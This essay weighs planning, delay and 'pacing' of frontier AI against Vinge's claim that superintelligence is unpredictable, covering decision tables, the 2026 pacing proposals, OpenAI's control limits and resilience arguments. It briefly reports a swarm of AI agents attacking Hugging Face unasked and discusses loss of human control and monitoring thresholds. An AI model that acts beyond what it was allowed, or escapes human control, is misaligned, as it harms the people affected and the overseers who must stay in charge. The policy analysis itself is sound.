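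Anders Sandberg complained that the claim of unpredictability ends inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does. He thought it also made people feel helpless, because they came to see the event as all-powerful and inevitable. Robin Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to analyse what might come afterwards. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that if the transition were gradual, it would be "a matter of life and death" to think about what superhumans might be like.

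Planning also requires less knowledge than prediction. A driver doesn't know whether or how she will crash, but she wears a seat belt because it improves her chances in most crashes. She can rely on records of millions of accidents. No such records exist for superintelligence, so people planning for it have to rely on their understanding of how it might go wrong. For example, being able to tell when a model is deceiving its testers helps developers whatever goals the model turns out to have. Some preparations, such as protecting a model from thieves, are also useful before superintelligence arrives.

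If planning for superintelligence is pointless because nobody can foresee the results, then nobody can foresee the benefits either. A company could not then defend building it by listing the diseases it will cure.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Their success is good evidence that people can change the risk, but it does not show that they can make the risk from superintelligence small.

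### When it pays to wait

Suppose a government can let developers build a superintelligence now or make them wait ten years. The project could go well, have mixed results or end in catastrophe. The values in the table are made up, and zero stands for never building it. A delayed catastrophe is less bad than an immediate one because people get ten more years first.

| Choice | Goes well | Mixed | Catastrophe | Average with equal weights | Worst case |
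|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 100 | 20 | −90 | 10 | −90 |
| Delay and learn nothing | 70 | 5 | −60 | 5 | −60 |
| Delay and spot any catastrophe in time to cancel | 70 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

If we learn nothing by waiting and give each outcome a weight of one-third, proceeding is better, averaging 10 against 5 for delaying. But if we split "catastrophe" into "extinction" and "permanent loss of control", with the same values for both, each of the four outcomes gets a weight of one-quarter. Proceeding then averages −15 and delaying about −11, so the change in wording reverses the advice.

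Worst-case reasoning ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it favours delay, however unlikely a catastrophe from proceeding is. But the result depends on which disasters are considered. During a ten-year delay, a pandemic might kill people whom a superintelligence could have saved. If that were as bad as the catastrophe from proceeding, the rule would no longer favour delay.

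The case for delay is strongest when people can use the time to learn something. If researchers were certain to recognise a coming catastrophe and cancel the project, delaying would average 25. With these numbers and equal weights, delay is still better if they have more than a one-in-four chance of spotting the danger and never cancel a safe project by mistake. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can be worth giving something up to keep an option open when a decision is irreversible and better information is on the way. Their example was developing a natural area, which is hard to undo.

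This argument for caution works only if people expect to foresee more later. If the strong unpredictability claim is true, they can learn nothing about the world after superintelligence. Ten years of study would then not help them recognise a catastrophe, and the third row of the table would no longer apply.

Pausing AI development could also delay advances that would save lives. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast on AI, discussed how an eighteen-month pause would affect cancer cures. Cancer kills around ten million people each year, so if AI would otherwise have brought a cure, about 15 million people would die because of the pause, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the pause would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points. If AI would otherwise have prevented all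 deaths, the pause would have to lower that chance by about 1.1 points. Those reductions are small, but nobody can show that a particular pause would achieve them.

### Vinge's avalanche

Rivals could also undo the benefit of waiting. Suppose a less careful rival might build superintelligence during the ten years, and its version would be worth −20 on average. Even if waiting were certain to expose the danger, it would be better than proceeding only if the rival had less than a one-in-three chance of finishing first.

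Vinge thought competition made superintelligence unavoidable, even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it. But he also wrote that "we are the initiators", and he thought people could make a better outcome more likely through small choices at the start, though the right choices might not be obvious. In 1998 he said that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

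This position makes sense only with the mild form of his claim, since nobody can steer superintelligence toward a better outcome without some idea of where it will lead. The speed of development is then also one of the conditions that people might influence, even if they can't prevent superintelligence.

Vinge was wary of his own attraction to the idea of inevitability. When Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that the singularity was good and nearly inevitable, Vinge remarked that many successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects inevitability outright and argues that regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

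The usual modern version of Vinge's argument is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and sometimes steal secrets. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. Limits on American computing power would, according to the article, shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If these estimates are right, delay would weaken the American companies' competitive position but would still be of some use.

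### The calls to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. It suggests that the US could start alone, because Chinese companies would then have less capable models to learn from or steal.

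Amodei (2026) joined the call in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

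Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from models that weak. He thought they could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. This value-of-information argument assumes that lessons from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones, which nobody has been able to test.

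Opponents objected for very different reasons. President Trump called the idea a conspiracy, according to ModelTalk. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China described it as a "Cold War tactic". Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the companies may be sincere but would also gain strategically from the extra time. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race increases the danger, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning.

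*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) supports the general idea of pacing but says that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* doubts that the debate should centre on whether AI will rapidly improve itself. The decision table partly supports that doubt, because none of its rows requires an intelligence explosion. A catastrophe that takes ten years to develop could be as bad as one that takes ten days, although people would have more time to notice it.

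On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation, including risk assessments before training begins, outside tests, and powers for the authorities to block unsafe models. Companies would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of this wait. To improve security and alignment, Anthropic also moved the start of main training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks.

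If a generation of models would otherwise take six months and all progress stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow progress by about 7% and a 75-day wait by about 30%. Companies could make progress in other ways during the wait, so the real effect would probably be smaller. The wait may matter more for what researchers learn about each model before companies use it to help build another.

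The leading companies have also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to slow the pace, not stop. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

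OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, comes closest to Vinge's reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in it that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

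The word "may" is important because people control some things they don't understand, as a shepherd controls a dog. The harder problem is finding a measure for the limit. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces of text. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether people can understand the model's plans or switch it off. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the model.

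### Preparing for failures instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that there is a point past which no one can forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet rather than treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because companies and institutions take time to change how they work. In a later essay, they argue that AI will not have sudden effects when it crosses some threshold of capability.

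In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Because the future is uncertain, they argue that society should become more resilient. If nobody knows which failure will come, it makes sense to prepare for many. For example, software companies can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. These measures help whether the threat comes from a criminal, a careless company or a machine.

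Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands could make society more fragile. If a country relied on three approved systems, one shared flaw could affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once. In *At a glance*, they list a May 2026 essay that questions whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention and warns against skipping "the hard work of AI governance".

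Resilience works best against harm that people can survive and learn from. If better defences stop 99 out of 100 cyberattacks, engineers can repair the damage from the remaining one and close the gap. They could not recover in this way if the one failure meant permanently losing control to a superintelligence. The proposal therefore depends on Narayanan and Kapoor being right that superintelligence will not suddenly produce such a failure.

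One prediction in their 2025 essay already looks doubtful. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, but by November 2026 specialised systems had at least caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. This is weak evidence about loss of control, though it suggests that human abilities may be easier to exceed than they thought.

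Their proposals can be combined with pacing, which Leicht describes as going faster when security and resilience are good enough and slowing down when institutions cannot keep up. If hospitals needed a year to repair weaknesses that a new model could exploit in a week, a government could delay the model's release while they made the repairs. The government would need to know what the model can do and how long the repairs take, but not what the world will look like after superintelligence.
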